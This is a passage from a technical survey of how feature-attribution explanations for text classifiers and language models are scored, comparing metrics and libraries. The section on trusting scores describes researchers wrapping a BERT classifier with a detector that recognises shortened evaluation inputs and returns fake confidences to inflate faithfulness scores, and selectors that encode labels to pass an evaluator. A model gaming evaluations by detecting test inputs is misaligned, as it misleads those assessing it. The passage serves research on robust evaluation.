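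Edin and colleagues propose normalising AOPC to address a different problem, which is that models differ in how much deleting words can change their confidence. They rescale the score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could produce. Suppose an explainer scores 0.25 on a model where the possible range is 0.1 to 0.3, and 0.40 on a model where it is 0.3 to 0.8. The raw score is higher on the second model, but the normalised score is higher on the first, at 0.75 compared with 0.20. Finding the exact limits takes a lot of computation because even ten words have more than 3.6 million orderings, so longer texts need an approximate search. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs, and it never changes which of two explainers scores better on a single text.

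### Whether the metrics rank explainers alike

If removal metrics all measured the same quality, they would put explainers in roughly the same order. Saifullah and colleagues checked this for models that process documents such as forms, receipts and scanned letters. They applied 13 explainers to four models and eight datasets. Two of the models were BERT and RoBERTa, which use only the text, while the other two also use the layout of the page, and one of these uses its image as well. For each pair of metrics, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the explainers:

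| Metric | What it measures | Agreement with the other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | fall in confidence as the top features are removed | strong |
| Area between curves | gap between removing the least and the most important features first | strong |
| Leave-one-out correlation | match between each attribution and the fall without that feature | strong |
| Faithfulness correlation | match between summed attributions and the fall, for random groups of features | strong |
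| Sufficiency | recovery of confidence as the top features are restored | strong |
| Sensitivity-N | squared error of the attributions as predictions, for random groups | moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | match between the size of an attribution and the size of the change | weak, and only with leave-one-out correlation |
| Infidelity | squared error, with random noise | none |
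| Monotonicity | whether confidence rises at every step as features are restored | none |

Monotonicity failed because nearly every explanation scored 0. The score is 1 if the model's confidence never dips and 0 if it dips even slightly.

Infidelity gave almost the same score to every explainer except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider the metric unreliable, but the problem seems specific to their version. They compared the full input with a blank input plus noise, so every comparison removed all the features at once and could show little about which ones mattered. Sensitivity-N uses the same squared error but removes random groups of features, and it agreed moderately well with the other metrics. Papers that report infidelity should therefore describe how the inputs were changed.

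Five of the metrics agree strongly, which is encouraging for anyone who has time to compute only one. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they measure faithfulness, because they all replace features in the same way. If the model handles the replacements badly, all five scores will be affected. The area between curves is also computed partly from the AOPC curve, so these two metrics were almost certain to agree.

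Occlusion had the best average rank on faithfulness, followed by attention, then a method that replaces one feature group at a time, then Integrated Gradients. Occlusion and the one-at-a-time method had an advantage because they compute their scores with the same replacements as the metrics, as LIME did in ERASER. Attention had no such advantage, so its second place is more surprising, especially since it had trailed gradients and LIME on comprehensiveness in ERASER. Many of the differences between explainers were not statistically significant, and Saifullah and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets and models before preferring one explainer.

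Explainers that score well can still produce very different explanations of the same model. For one model and a set of scanned documents, Saifullah and colleagues measured the share of the top 10% of features that came from the page image rather than the text or layout. The share was 18% with Integrated Gradients, 59% with occlusion and 83% with attention. All three were among the best explainers in the study, but a user who wanted to know whether the model relies mainly on the text or the page image would get opposite answers from Integrated Gradients and attention.

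### Testing the predictor that an explanation induces

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) propose scoring explanations without deleting anything. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation.

The evaluation uses tables of data rather than text. For SHAP and LIME, it plots each feature's attributions against the feature's values, such as patients' ages, and averages the attributions within each of 20 ranges to get a curve. To predict the model's output for a new case, it reads each feature's curve at that case's value and adds up the readings and a constant. It fits nothing else, so that a good result reflects the explanation rather than a learning algorithm. The score is R², computed against the model's predictions for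 new cases. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Two methods that produce curves directly scored between them. Accumulated local effects scored 0.713, and partial dependence, which shows the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value, scored 0.702. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.416, so the test responds to the explanation's content.

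The ranking of the explainers depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible approximation of the model that uses one curve per feature. On five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP was indeed 0.005 worse than partial dependence. On the real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP was 0.096 better.

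Selbæk and Hammer also built curves from the model's own predictions, without an explainer, to see how much of the score comes from the averaging. For this comparison, they gave each curve a fitted weight. The curves without an explainer scored 0.781, SHAP 0.823, partial dependence 0.805 and LIME 0.762. They conclude that the explanations add something. This is true of SHAP and partial dependence, though the gain is small, but LIME did worse than using no explainer.

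To see how their test relates to five established metrics, they computed rank correlations in two ways. One pools all datasets and models, and the other ranks the four explainers separately for each trained model and averages the results:

| Established metric | What it measures | Pooled | Within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | whether attributions track falls in the output | 0.628 | 0.452 |
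| Infidelity | error of attributions as predictions | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-sensitivity | how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Complexity | how widely the attributions are spread | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Sparseness | how concentrated the attributions are | 0.190 | 0.012 |

The last column matters more to someone choosing an explainer for a particular model. There, the new test agrees moderately with the two faithfulness metrics and hardly at all with the others. In the pooled column, infidelity looks almost unrelated to the new test. Pooling texts similarly changed the agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients in the Thermostat replication.

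Selbæk and Hammer then damaged explanations on purpose and counted how often each metric rated the intact version better. Faithfulness correlation did so in 98.0% of comparisons on average, their own test in 96.7% and max-sensitivity in 95.8%. Infidelity usually rated the intact explanation better than one with added noise, but rated it better than a shuffled one only 34.7% of the time. Complexity and sparseness rated the damaged version better about two thirds of the time. They measure how concentrated an explanation is, and a wrong explanation can be very concentrated. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the curves rather than the original attributions may have favoured the new method.

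Applying the idea to language models would be difficult because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. In "not bad, great", one can match four of the five probabilities exactly by starting from 0.8, adding 0.7 for "not" and 0.1 for "great", and subtracting 0.7 for "bad". But these numbers give "not great" a probability of 1.6 instead of 0.2. No set of fixed word scores can match all five, so even the best explanation of this kind would get less than a perfect score. Selbæk and Hammer address this by also estimating how much of a model's behaviour separate curves could capture, which helps to distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no such explanation can describe. That estimate is a true upper limit only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

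## Running a comparison with a scoring library

ferret, the scoring library that Attanasio and colleagues released in 2022, works with text classifiers hosted by Hugging Face. The user loads a classifier and its tokenizer by name and passes both to ferret's Benchmark object. One function returns the probability of each class. Another runs the explainers on a text for a class that the user specifies, and a third scores the explanations. The whole comparison takes about ten lines of code. For "Great movie for a great nap!", Attanasio and colleagues specified the class Positive, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.92. ferret printed these scores:

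| Explainer | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Leave-one-out correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.01 | −0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

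The last row is the standard form of Integrated Gradients. The row above it leaves out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

### Reading the scores

SHAP has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but Integrated Gradients times input has the best leave-one-out correlation. Its lead in that last column is only one pair of tokens. ferret uses Kendall's tau for this correlation, and seven tokens make 21 pairs. A tau of 0.52 means that 16 pairs are in the same order as the falls in confidence, and 0.43 means that 15 are.

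The same explainer has a sufficiency of 1.00, the worst possible score. This can't be a measured value, because sufficiency can't exceed the model's confidence in the full text, which is 0.92 here. In its source code, ferret drops every token with a negative score before computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If no tokens are left, it returns 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency without running the test. Here, Integrated Gradients times input gave all seven tokens negative scores, from −0.09 for the first "Great" to −0.24 for "nap", so none were left to test.

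This explainer's ranking may be quite good. It ranks the first "Great" highest, the second "great" close behind and "nap" last, much as SHAP does. If ferret had kept the negative scores, it would have deleted "Great" first. The leave-one-out correlation uses all the scores, so this explainer can come first in one column and last in another.

The rule also affects explainers that have some positive scores. LIME and the plain gradient both rank "nap" highest, so ferret deletes it first for both, but LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.01 and the gradient's is 0.34. LIME gives positive scores only to "nap", the exclamation mark and "for", so ferret never deletes either "great" when it tests LIME, and the model's average confidence in Positive stays at about 0.91. All seven of the gradient's scores are positive, so ferret deletes both occurrences of "great" and eventually the whole sentence.

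Having only positive scores also helps the gradient on sufficiency. At the last cut, ferret keeps every word the gradient selected, which is the full sentence, so the fall in confidence is zero by definition. ferret skips any cut that selects the same words as the one before, which leaves seven selections for the gradient. Without the last one, its sufficiency would be about 0.25 instead of 0.21. That wouldn't change its rank here, but it could in a closer comparison.

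### What the example supports

Attanasio and colleagues call SHAP the best explainer for this sentence and conclude from its explanation that the word "great" pushes the classifier towards Positive regardless of context. The scores give this some support. When ferret kept only SHAP's top words, the model's confidence in Positive averaged 0.83, compared with 0.39 for LIME's. But one sentence cannot show what the model does regardless of context. Testing that would require running the model on other sarcastic sentences, with and without "great".

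Attanasio and colleagues then averaged the scores over ten hate-speech posts from HateXplain. SHAP and the gradient had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, SHAP had the best leave-one-out correlation (0.41), and the gradient best matched the words people had marked. They describe this sample as a demonstration, but write in their abstract that specific methods give "consistently better explanations" and are preferable for transformers.

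Ten posts are too few for that. If two explainers were equally good, one of them would still win on at least eight of ten posts about 11% of the time, and comparing six explainers creates more opportunities for one to win by chance. The posts also all have the same label, and a single classifier processed them. The result is a reason to include SHAP in a larger test on the user's own model. In *Interpreto attribution tutorial*, Jourdan and Poché say that stable scores on two related metrics, insertion and deletion, need about 1,000 samples.

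### How the libraries' defaults differ

Other libraries make different choices about how to change the text and what to measure. ERASER is included for comparison:

| Resource | Texts | Faithfulness metrics | Change to the text | Amount changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | classified | comprehensiveness, sufficiency | deletes tokens | top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% |
| ferret | classified | the same two, leave-one-out correlation | deletes tokens | top 10 to 100% in steps of 10, positive scores only |
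| EvalxNLP | classified | soft versions of the same two, and two scores for dropping top tokens | for the soft versions, blanks part of each token's embedding | depends on each token's score |
| Interpreto | classified and generated | insertion, deletion | masks words or tokens | 0 to 100% in 100 steps |
| Captum | classified and generated | infidelity | set by the user | set by the user, 10 random changes per text |
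| Inseq | generated | none | | |

The choice of cuts can reverse a ranking. Suppose explainer A finds one decisive phrase immediately, while explainer B finds more of the evidence but ranks it lower. These are invented falls in confidence:

| Share of tokens removed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
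| Explainer B | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A has the higher comprehensiveness score with ERASER's cuts (0.20 to B's 0.13), but B has the higher score with ferret's (0.46 to A's 0.30). An explanation scores higher with ERASER's cuts if it ranks the most important words early, while ferret's cuts give more weight to what happens after most of the text is removed.

ferret also changes one of ERASER's plausibility scores. ERASER counts a span as a match if its overlap with a human span is above 0.5, while ferret averages the overlap itself over all the selected tokens. In the earlier example of the film with two wonderful leads, explainer A's broken-up selection had an IOU F1 of 0 in ERASER. It shares three tokens with the annotator's five, and the two selections cover seven tokens in total, so ferret would give it 0.43. Both papers could call the result IOU.

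### Partial blanking in EvalxNLP

Dhaini and colleagues built EvalxNLP in 2025 partly because they thought deleting whole tokens was an inaccurate way to measure faithfulness. Their soft metrics keep every token in place but set a random part of its embedding to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, tokens with higher importance scores lose more of their embedding, and for soft sufficiency they keep more. Two explainers that rank tokens identically can therefore get different results if the sizes of their scores differ.

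These are some of their results for Movie Reviews, on which they compared eight explainers. AUC-TP is the area under a curve of the model's performance as the top tokens are masked, and FAD is a similar measure of how steeply performance falls when they are dropped:

| Explainer | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | AUC-TP (lower is better) | FAD (lower is better) |
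|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.956 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.488 | 0.920 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.882 |

Dhaini and colleagues write that DeepLIFT is the most faithful, particularly on the soft metrics, but in their own table it ranks seventh of the eight methods on soft comprehensiveness and sixth on soft sufficiency. It ranks first only on FAD. The gradient ranks first on both soft metrics and last on FAD. LIME ranks first on AUC-TP and last on soft comprehensiveness. SHAP, which did best in ferret's example, ranks seventh on soft sufficiency and last on AUC-TP.

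The gradient may lead on soft comprehensiveness partly because it spreads its scores evenly. An explainer that gives many tokens fairly high scores causes more blanking overall, and the two explainers with the least concentrated scores ranked first and second. But LIME also spreads its scores more evenly than most and came last, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Words, logits and masks in Interpreto

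*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a library with ten explainers. By default, the library explains logits, because softmax makes the probability of one class depend on the scores of all the others. But its metrics use probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1, which makes the area under the curve easier to interpret, according to Interpreto's *Deletion*.

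An explainer that uses logits can lose points when the metric uses probabilities. Suppose a model gives a text a 0.92 probability of being positive. Removing one word lowers the logits of all the classes by 1, and removing another lowers only the Positive logit, by 0.5. Occlusion on logits ranks the first word higher. But removing that word doesn't change the probability at all, while removing the second lowers it to 0.87. An explainer that ranked the second word first would therefore get a better score on the deletion metric. Setting both the explainer and the metric to probabilities removes the conflict, although the explanation then describes each word's effect on the probability instead of the logit.

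Poché and colleagues also made words the default unit, since fragments of words are hard to interpret. For gradient methods, Interpreto scores the tokens and then combines their scores using the mean, sum, maximum or another rule the user chooses. Suppose one word has two tokens with scores of 0.4 and −0.3, and another has a single token with a score of 0.2. The maximum ranks the first word higher (0.4), but the mean (0.05) and the sum (0.1) rank the second word higher.

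Interpreto masks the words in order of importance and measures the area under the whole curve. As with the leave-one-out correlation, an explanation whose values are all negative still gets a real score, provided the software ranks the words by their signed values. DEEL, the project behind a related library, advises against taking absolute values before running these metrics. It also warns that the number of steps and the maximum share of the input removed "may drastically change the score".

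Interpreto's documentation is inconsistent about its defaults:

- Poché and colleagues write that gradient methods multiply the gradient by the input by default, but Interpreto's *API* gives the default as no multiplication.
- They give words as the default unit, while comments in Jourdan and Poché's tutorial give tokens.
- The tutorial prints "higher is better" next to a deletion score and "lower is better" next to an insertion score. The reference pages, including Interpreto's *Insertion*, have it the other way round, which is correct.

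Someone who followed the tutorial's labels would pick the worst explainer as the best. The multiplication also affects the ranking a great deal. In ferret's example, the gradient ranked second on comprehensiveness without it and last with it. Setting these options explicitly is safer than relying on any description of the defaults.

### Metrics that the user has to complete

Captum is a general library for PyTorch models, and both ferret and EvalxNLP use it to compute their gradient explanations. Captum's *Metrics* lists only two scores, infidelity and maximum sensitivity. Maximum sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For infidelity, users have to write the function that alters the input, and the ranking of explainers can depend on that function. A poor choice can give nearly every explainer the same score, as in Saifullah and colleagues' study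 of document models.

By default, the maximum sensitivity metric adds random changes of up to 0.02 to the input numbers. This works for pixel brightness, but a token's ID is only its position in a list, so the user has to apply the changes to the embeddings instead. Low sensitivity is not evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that returned the same scores for every text would have a sensitivity of zero.

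### What changes for generated text

A generative model makes a separate prediction for every output token, and each depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If an explainer removes a prompt word and records the fall in log-probability for each output token, these falls add up to the word's effect on the whole answer. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists log-probability as the default and plain probability as an option. The choice affects which output tokens seem to depend most on a word. If removing the word lowers one token's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 and another's from 0.02 to 0.002, the first token has the larger fall in probability (0.45 against 0.018),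 but the second has the larger fall in log-probability (2.30 against 0.69).

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* introduced these functions in 2023. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies them to a prompt that describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include". The prompt has 18 tokens and the answer being explained has 15, so the explanation is a matrix of 270 scores. The model had just produced an answer that mentioned travel, golf and hiking, but the answer being explained is about playing guitar and spending time with family. Captum will explain any answer the user supplies, so it is worth checking that the model wrote it.

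The tutorial also shows that the scores depend on what replaces a removed phrase. By default, Captum's templates replace the phrase with nothing, so removing "Dave" leaves the sentence without a subject. The tutorial instead replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". Compared with Seattle, Palm Coast makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely, but comparing it with another city could reverse the signs. Captum can average over several replacements, and it can change the city and state together so that the sentence doesn't place Seattle in Florida.

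In Captum, LIME and Kernel SHAP give scores only for the whole answer, so users can't compare them with other explainers on a single output token. Version 0.8 added two gradient methods to the one already available for generated text, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) describe *Inseq*, a library designed specifically for generated text. It can explain why a model wrote one token instead of another. In one example from Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, the prompt asks which of two routes to work is faster, and the library explains the difference between the probabilities of "1" and "2". An explanation of "1" alone would also include the parts of the prompt that call for a number.

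For gradient methods, Inseq by default takes the length of each token's vector of scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1 for every output token. Because this makes all the scores positive, a prompt word that made the output less likely can look just as important as one that made it more likely, and a rule like ferret's would have no negative scores to drop. The rescaling also hides how much each output token depended on the input overall, since the scores add up to 1 whether the token depended on the prompt heavily or hardly at all.

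For translation models, Inseq scores only the source sentence by default, according to its *Attribution Methods*. Users can also include the translation written so far. This lowers the source words' share, so studies that set this option differently aren't comparable.

Inseq is still under development (Gitpedia lists version 0.7.0 as released in February 2026), but it has no faithfulness metrics. EvalxNLP and ferret have them but are built around classification. As of 2026, Interpreto seems to be the only library compared here with ready-made faithfulness metrics for generated text.

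Interpreto's deletion metric averages over all the output tokens, many of which may depend more on the preceding words of the answer than on the prompt. If two explainers differ by 0.3 on ten important tokens of a 300-token answer and score the same on the rest, their averages differ by only 0.01, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A user who cares about a particular name, number or verdict in the answer should choose those tokens before running the comparison and score the explainers only on them.

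## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

People who use a scoring library usually assume that a better score means a better explanation. Hsia and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 by trying to get good scores for bad explanations. The title of their paper refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

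The shortened texts used for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are out-of-distribution inputs, so a program can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues used this to build a wrapper around an existing classifier:

1. They ran the classifier and an explainer on the training texts and made two shortened copies of each text, one with only the top 10% of tokens and one without them.
2. They trained a second BERT model, the detector, to tell the three kinds of text apart and to name the predicted class that the highlights were for. With positive and negative reviews there are five cases: a whole text, and two kinds of shortened text for each class.
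3. The wrapper passes whole texts to the original classifier and returns its output unchanged. For highlights that explain a positive prediction, it returns a confidence of 1 in Positive. For a text stripped of such highlights, it returns 0.

In their example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words, the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper returns 0 instead of 0.4, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7.

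Someone who uses the wrapped classifier on ordinary reviews notices nothing. Its F1 score on ERASER's Movie Reviews is 92.4 with or without the wrapper, and the highlights are the same. (LIME runs the model on shortened copies, so its highlights are only certain to stay the same if it uses the unwrapped classifier.) The scores change a great deal:

| Explainer, Movie Reviews | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sufficiency | With wrapper |
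|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random highlights | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random highlights with the wrapper have a much higher comprehensiveness than LIME without it, although nobody consulted the classifier to choose them.

The table uses ERASER's sign for sufficiency. Hsia and colleagues reverse it, add the two scores and point out that the sum can't exceed 1. In ERASER's sign, their sum is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency:

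[p(x) − p(x without r)] − [p(x) − p(r alone)] = p(r alone) − p(x without r)

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels out the classifier's confidence in the whole text, so the total is a difference between two probabilities and can be at most 1. A wrapper with a perfect detector always reaches this limit, whichever words the explainer highlights. On BoolQ, the wrapper raised LIME's total from 0.16 to 1.00. On Movie Reviews, the totals rose to between 0.74 and 0.82, almost entirely through comprehensiveness. If the classifier's confidence in a whole text is 0.9, comprehensiveness can rise to 0.9, but sufficiency can't fall below −0.1.

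This limit also casts doubt on the random row. Attention's 0.89 implies an average confidence of about 0.89 or more on whole film reviews. A sufficiency of −0.12 would then require full confidence on nearly every set of random highlights, but the detector classified only 85% of the texts correctly for that row. The paper reports identical random scores for BoolQ, where they are possible, so the Movie Reviews row is probably a copying mistake. The point about random highlights still holds, because LIME without the wrapper has a comprehensiveness of only 0.09 on BoolQ.

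### Highlights chosen from the label alone

Some systems classify a text using only highlighted words. One part, the selector, chooses the highlights, and another predicts the label from them. If the two parts train together, the selector can work out the label itself and encode it in its choice of highlights. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the selector highlights a full stop when a review is positive and a comma when it is negative.

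*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case in images of handwritten digits. A method called L2X selected a single pixel out of 784, and its second part predicted the right digit from that pixel 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show a digit's shape, but its position can be used as a code for one of the ten digits.

ROAR wouldn't detect this, because a model retrained on the selected pixels can also learn the code. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs with about half the features hidden at random. Because the choice of hidden features contains no code, the evaluator can only learn what the visible features reveal about the label. Given the pixels L2X selected, it predicted the label correctly 11.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Its accuracy was 86.7% on pixels selected by REAL-X, the researchers'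 own method, which they trained with the same kind of evaluator.

Codes can also arise without joint training. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) applied ordinary explainers to logic puzzles with known answers and hid the inputs they ranked as unimportant. Methods such as Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP rarely leaked information through the pattern of hidden inputs on simple puzzles, but most combinations of method and model did on some of the harder ones.

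Hsia and colleagues then tried to evade EVAL-X with highlights based only on the predicted label. For each token in the training reviews, they divided its frequency in one class by its frequency in the other. At test time, they highlighted the tokens in each review with the highest ratio for the class the classifier had predicted. They counted the highlights as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's 92.5%. They chose this cut-off themselves because Jethani and colleagues had mentioned only a sharp decline.

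| Highlighted tokens | Evaluator's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | caught |
| 5 | 77.6% | caught |
| 10 | 83.7% | passed |
| 20 | 89.4% | passed |
| 100 | 92.4% | passed |

The result for ten tokens is close to the cut-off and varied by about five percentage points between training runs of the evaluator, so some evaluators would have caught it. With 20 or more tokens, the evaluator's accuracy is clearly high enough. Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by highlighting any one token that makes it output the desired label.

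Unlike a code made of full stops and commas, a highlighted word like "superb" is real evidence that a review is positive, and the evaluator is right to use it. The highlights are still a bad explanation, because nothing links them to how the classifier reached its prediction. EVAL-X can't detect this because it never runs the classifier on the highlights. It can detect a selector whose choices carry no evidence, but an explanation can pass the test without being faithful.

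These highlights also encode the prediction to some extent. In a mixed review, the method highlights praise if the prediction is positive and complaints if it is negative, so the choice of words reveals the prediction. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this case formally in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if the choice of features helps to predict the label beyond what the features' values can account for. Puli and colleagues report that explanations written by a language model encoded the label on one of their tasks.

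### Honest users and public rankings

Hsia and colleagues argue that even honest users might wrap their models, because benchmark users are expected to optimise a metric within its rules. Lowering the error on ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, required real advances in computer vision, whereas a detector and a few lines of code can raise comprehensiveness without improving the explanations.

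This manipulation is less of a concern when a researcher runs LIME and Integrated Gradients on the same public classifier. That classifier has no wrapper, and the manipulation gives little indication of which method would score higher. The scores are much harder to trust when each team submits its own classifier along with its explanations, as on ERASER's results board, or when a company reports them to a regulator for a model that nobody else can run. An honest team that includes shortened texts in its training data will also change its scores without intending to, so higher comprehensiveness may reflect the classifier's training rather than a better explainer.

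The inflated scores are accurate in a sense, because the wrapped classifier does lose all its confidence when the highlighted words are removed. But removal metrics rely on a connection between a model's output on a stripped review and how it classifies the whole one, and this classifier has no such connection. Hsia and colleagues designed it that way, so their experiment doesn't measure how strong the connection is in ordinary models.

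### Optimising the scores openly

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and search for the explanation with the best scores. Hase and colleagues did this for selections of words, and Zhou and Shah (2022) did it for whole rankings in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*.

They used a RoBERTa classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Nineteen words have about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they used beam search, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word and repeats until every word has a place. The search optimized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the same quantity as Hsia and colleagues' total.

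The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the usual explainers, scored 0.682 and 0.033. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence and LIME took 4.75. When the search kept only one partial ranking at a time, it took 0.38 seconds per sentence and still beat LIME on both scores.

Zhou and Shah checked whether the search had merely exploited the two formulas. It did well on other removal metrics but wasn't always the best. Its rankings needed the fewest deletions to change the prediction (25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME), while occlusion and LIME correlated better with the effect of removing single words. Zhou and Shah also added noise to the rankings, because a ranking that depends on a few abnormal responses from the model should score much worse when words change places. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the others'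 but remained the best.

The search therefore shows fairly accurately how this model's confidence changes as words are removed. A user who wants exactly that seems to have little reason to prefer LIME. But the search's high comprehensiveness is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the search is designed to produce it. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with completeness. If the evaluation checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output, methods that guarantee this pass automatically.

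In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) took the idea further by training a network to produce explanations. They ran existing explainers, removed near-duplicates and kept only the explanations that did well on all ten of their faithfulness metrics. The network learned to imitate these explanations, and then to make its scores for groups of tokens match the effect of removing those tokens. They evaluated the network with the same ten metrics. On IMDb with a transformer, its average rank was 2.1 among nine methods, ahead of occlusion at 3.6. On AG News it tied with occlusion at 2.7, so the claim that it "consistently achieves the highest faithfulness" is a little too strong.

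The comparison also favours the new method in a less visible way, because LIME and Kernel SHAP used only ten samples per text, even fewer than Thermostat's 25.

Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation can be the best on all ten metrics, but only under a strong assumption. Whenever one group of words has a higher total score than another, removing it must change the output at least as much. In the invented example "not bad, great", deleting "bad" lowers the model's confidence by 0.7, while deleting "not bad" doesn't change it. Their scores can't be negative, so the total for "not bad" can't be lower than the score for "bad" alone, and no set of scores meets the condition for this text.

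Removal scores are still the usual evidence for a new method. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports that its graphs won all 40 faithfulness tests, one for each combination of five underlying explainers, two models, two datasets and two metrics. Both metrics rely on the assumption that removing highly attributed inputs makes the original output less likely, so an error in that assumption would affect all 40 results.

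### Planting the right answer

Researchers can test an explainer without relying on removal by training a model to use a cue they have chosen and checking whether the explainer finds it. Zhou and Shah point out that nobody can optimise directly for this kind of test, because the explainer isn't given the cue, just as a classifier isn't given the labels when it is tested.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took real datasets and added 20% more examples containing made-up tokens, which we can call #0 and #1. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

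- **One token:** #0 means the label is 0, and #1 means it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the model used the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut and were labeled according to it, every model trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right. Models trained on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. The check is weaker for the token in context, because all the test texts contain the third token and a model that ignored it would also pass. To discourage models from ignoring it, they also put single shortcut tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels.

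Their main score is precision, the share of an explainer's top tokens that belong to the shortcut. It counts one top token for the simplest shortcut and two for the others. These are the results for IMDb:

| Explainer | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
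| Gradient, average of vector | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The plain gradient is the best explainer for BERT when each token is scored by the length of its gradient vector, and among the worst when it is scored by the vector's average. For the LSTM, scoring by length finds a single-token shortcut every time but only about half of a two-token shortcut. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to BERT's mask token raises its precision on single tokens from 0.59 to 0.99. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes little difference in most cases.

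A failure in this test is strong evidence against an explainer, because if the model gets every label from one token and the explainer ranks another token first, the explainer has missed what the model used. Someone who suspects that a BERT classifier relies on a telltale word now has a good reason to avoid averaged gradients. Success is evidence only for similar cues and models. Bastings and colleagues also warn that their results come from one training run per model.

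Zhou and Shah's own planted tests show how much the kind of cue matters. They gave film-review sentences random labels, so that the original words were useless, and then added or swapped words to match the labels. The table shows the precision of five explainers and random scores:

| Explainer | Sentence added, positive texts only | Sentence added, both classes | Common words swapped, both classes |
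|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
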